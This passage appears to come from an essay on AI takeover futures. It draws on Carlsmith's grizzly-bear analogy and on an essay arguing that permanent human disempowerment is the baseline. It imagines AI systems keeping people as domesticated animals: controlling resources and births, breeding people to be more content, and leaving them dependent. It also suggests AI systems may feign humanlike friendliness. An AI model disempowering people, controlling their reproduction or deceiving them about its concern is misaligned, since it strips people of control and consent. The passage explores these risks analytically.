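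Foster had little to fear from an octopus. Carlsmith contrasts him with Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, filmed himself saying that he would die for them, and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. The director Werner Herzog, who made a film from Treadwell's footage, saw only indifference in the bears' faces, with no kinship or mercy. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, though they did not see him that way.

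Carlsmith expects that AI systems, unlike bears, will understand people extremely well and will often be funny and gracious. But developers train them to seem human, and they may have reasons to seem more human than they are. Friendly behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of concern in an AI system than in a bear, which does not know what people hope to see.

### Being kept

If an AI system cared about people, it might keep them much as people keep animals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers something like this likely. People would survive, perhaps very comfortably, on a tiny share of the available resources, while AI systems controlled the rest. The essay argues that people could be better off than farm animals because they would be useless to AI systems. Chickens suffer because farmers want something from them, but a sufficiently advanced AI system would want nothing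 that people could produce.

Animals have fared differently after people stopped needing them. Some horses became companions, but only after the horse population had collapsed, while Australia's camels became pests. Losing its use seems to help an animal only when somebody is fond of it and doesn't need the space it occupies. One commenter called the balance very fragile, because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would give people a real say.

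Even a kind keeper would have to make decisions that people now make for themselves. If people had a fixed share of resources, someone would have to limit births. Eight billion people growing in number by 1% a year would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years. The keeper would decide how many children people had, or set the limits within which they decided.

The keeper might also change people, as breeders changed foxes. Redwood Research counts it as death if an AI system changes someone without consent so much that they become an extremely different person. Selective breeding would not count as death under this definition, because no individual changes. Each generation would be born a little more content with its keeper than the last. Six generations were enough to change Belyaev's foxes, and would take about 150 years in people.

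A population can also become dependent without anyone selecting for it. By Lord and colleagues' definition, people who could no longer sustain themselves outside an environment that AI systems maintained would be domestic. It is as hard to judge whether such a life would be good as whether domestication has been good for animals. These people would certainly depend on the AI systems staying, as the house mice of St Kilda depended on the islanders.
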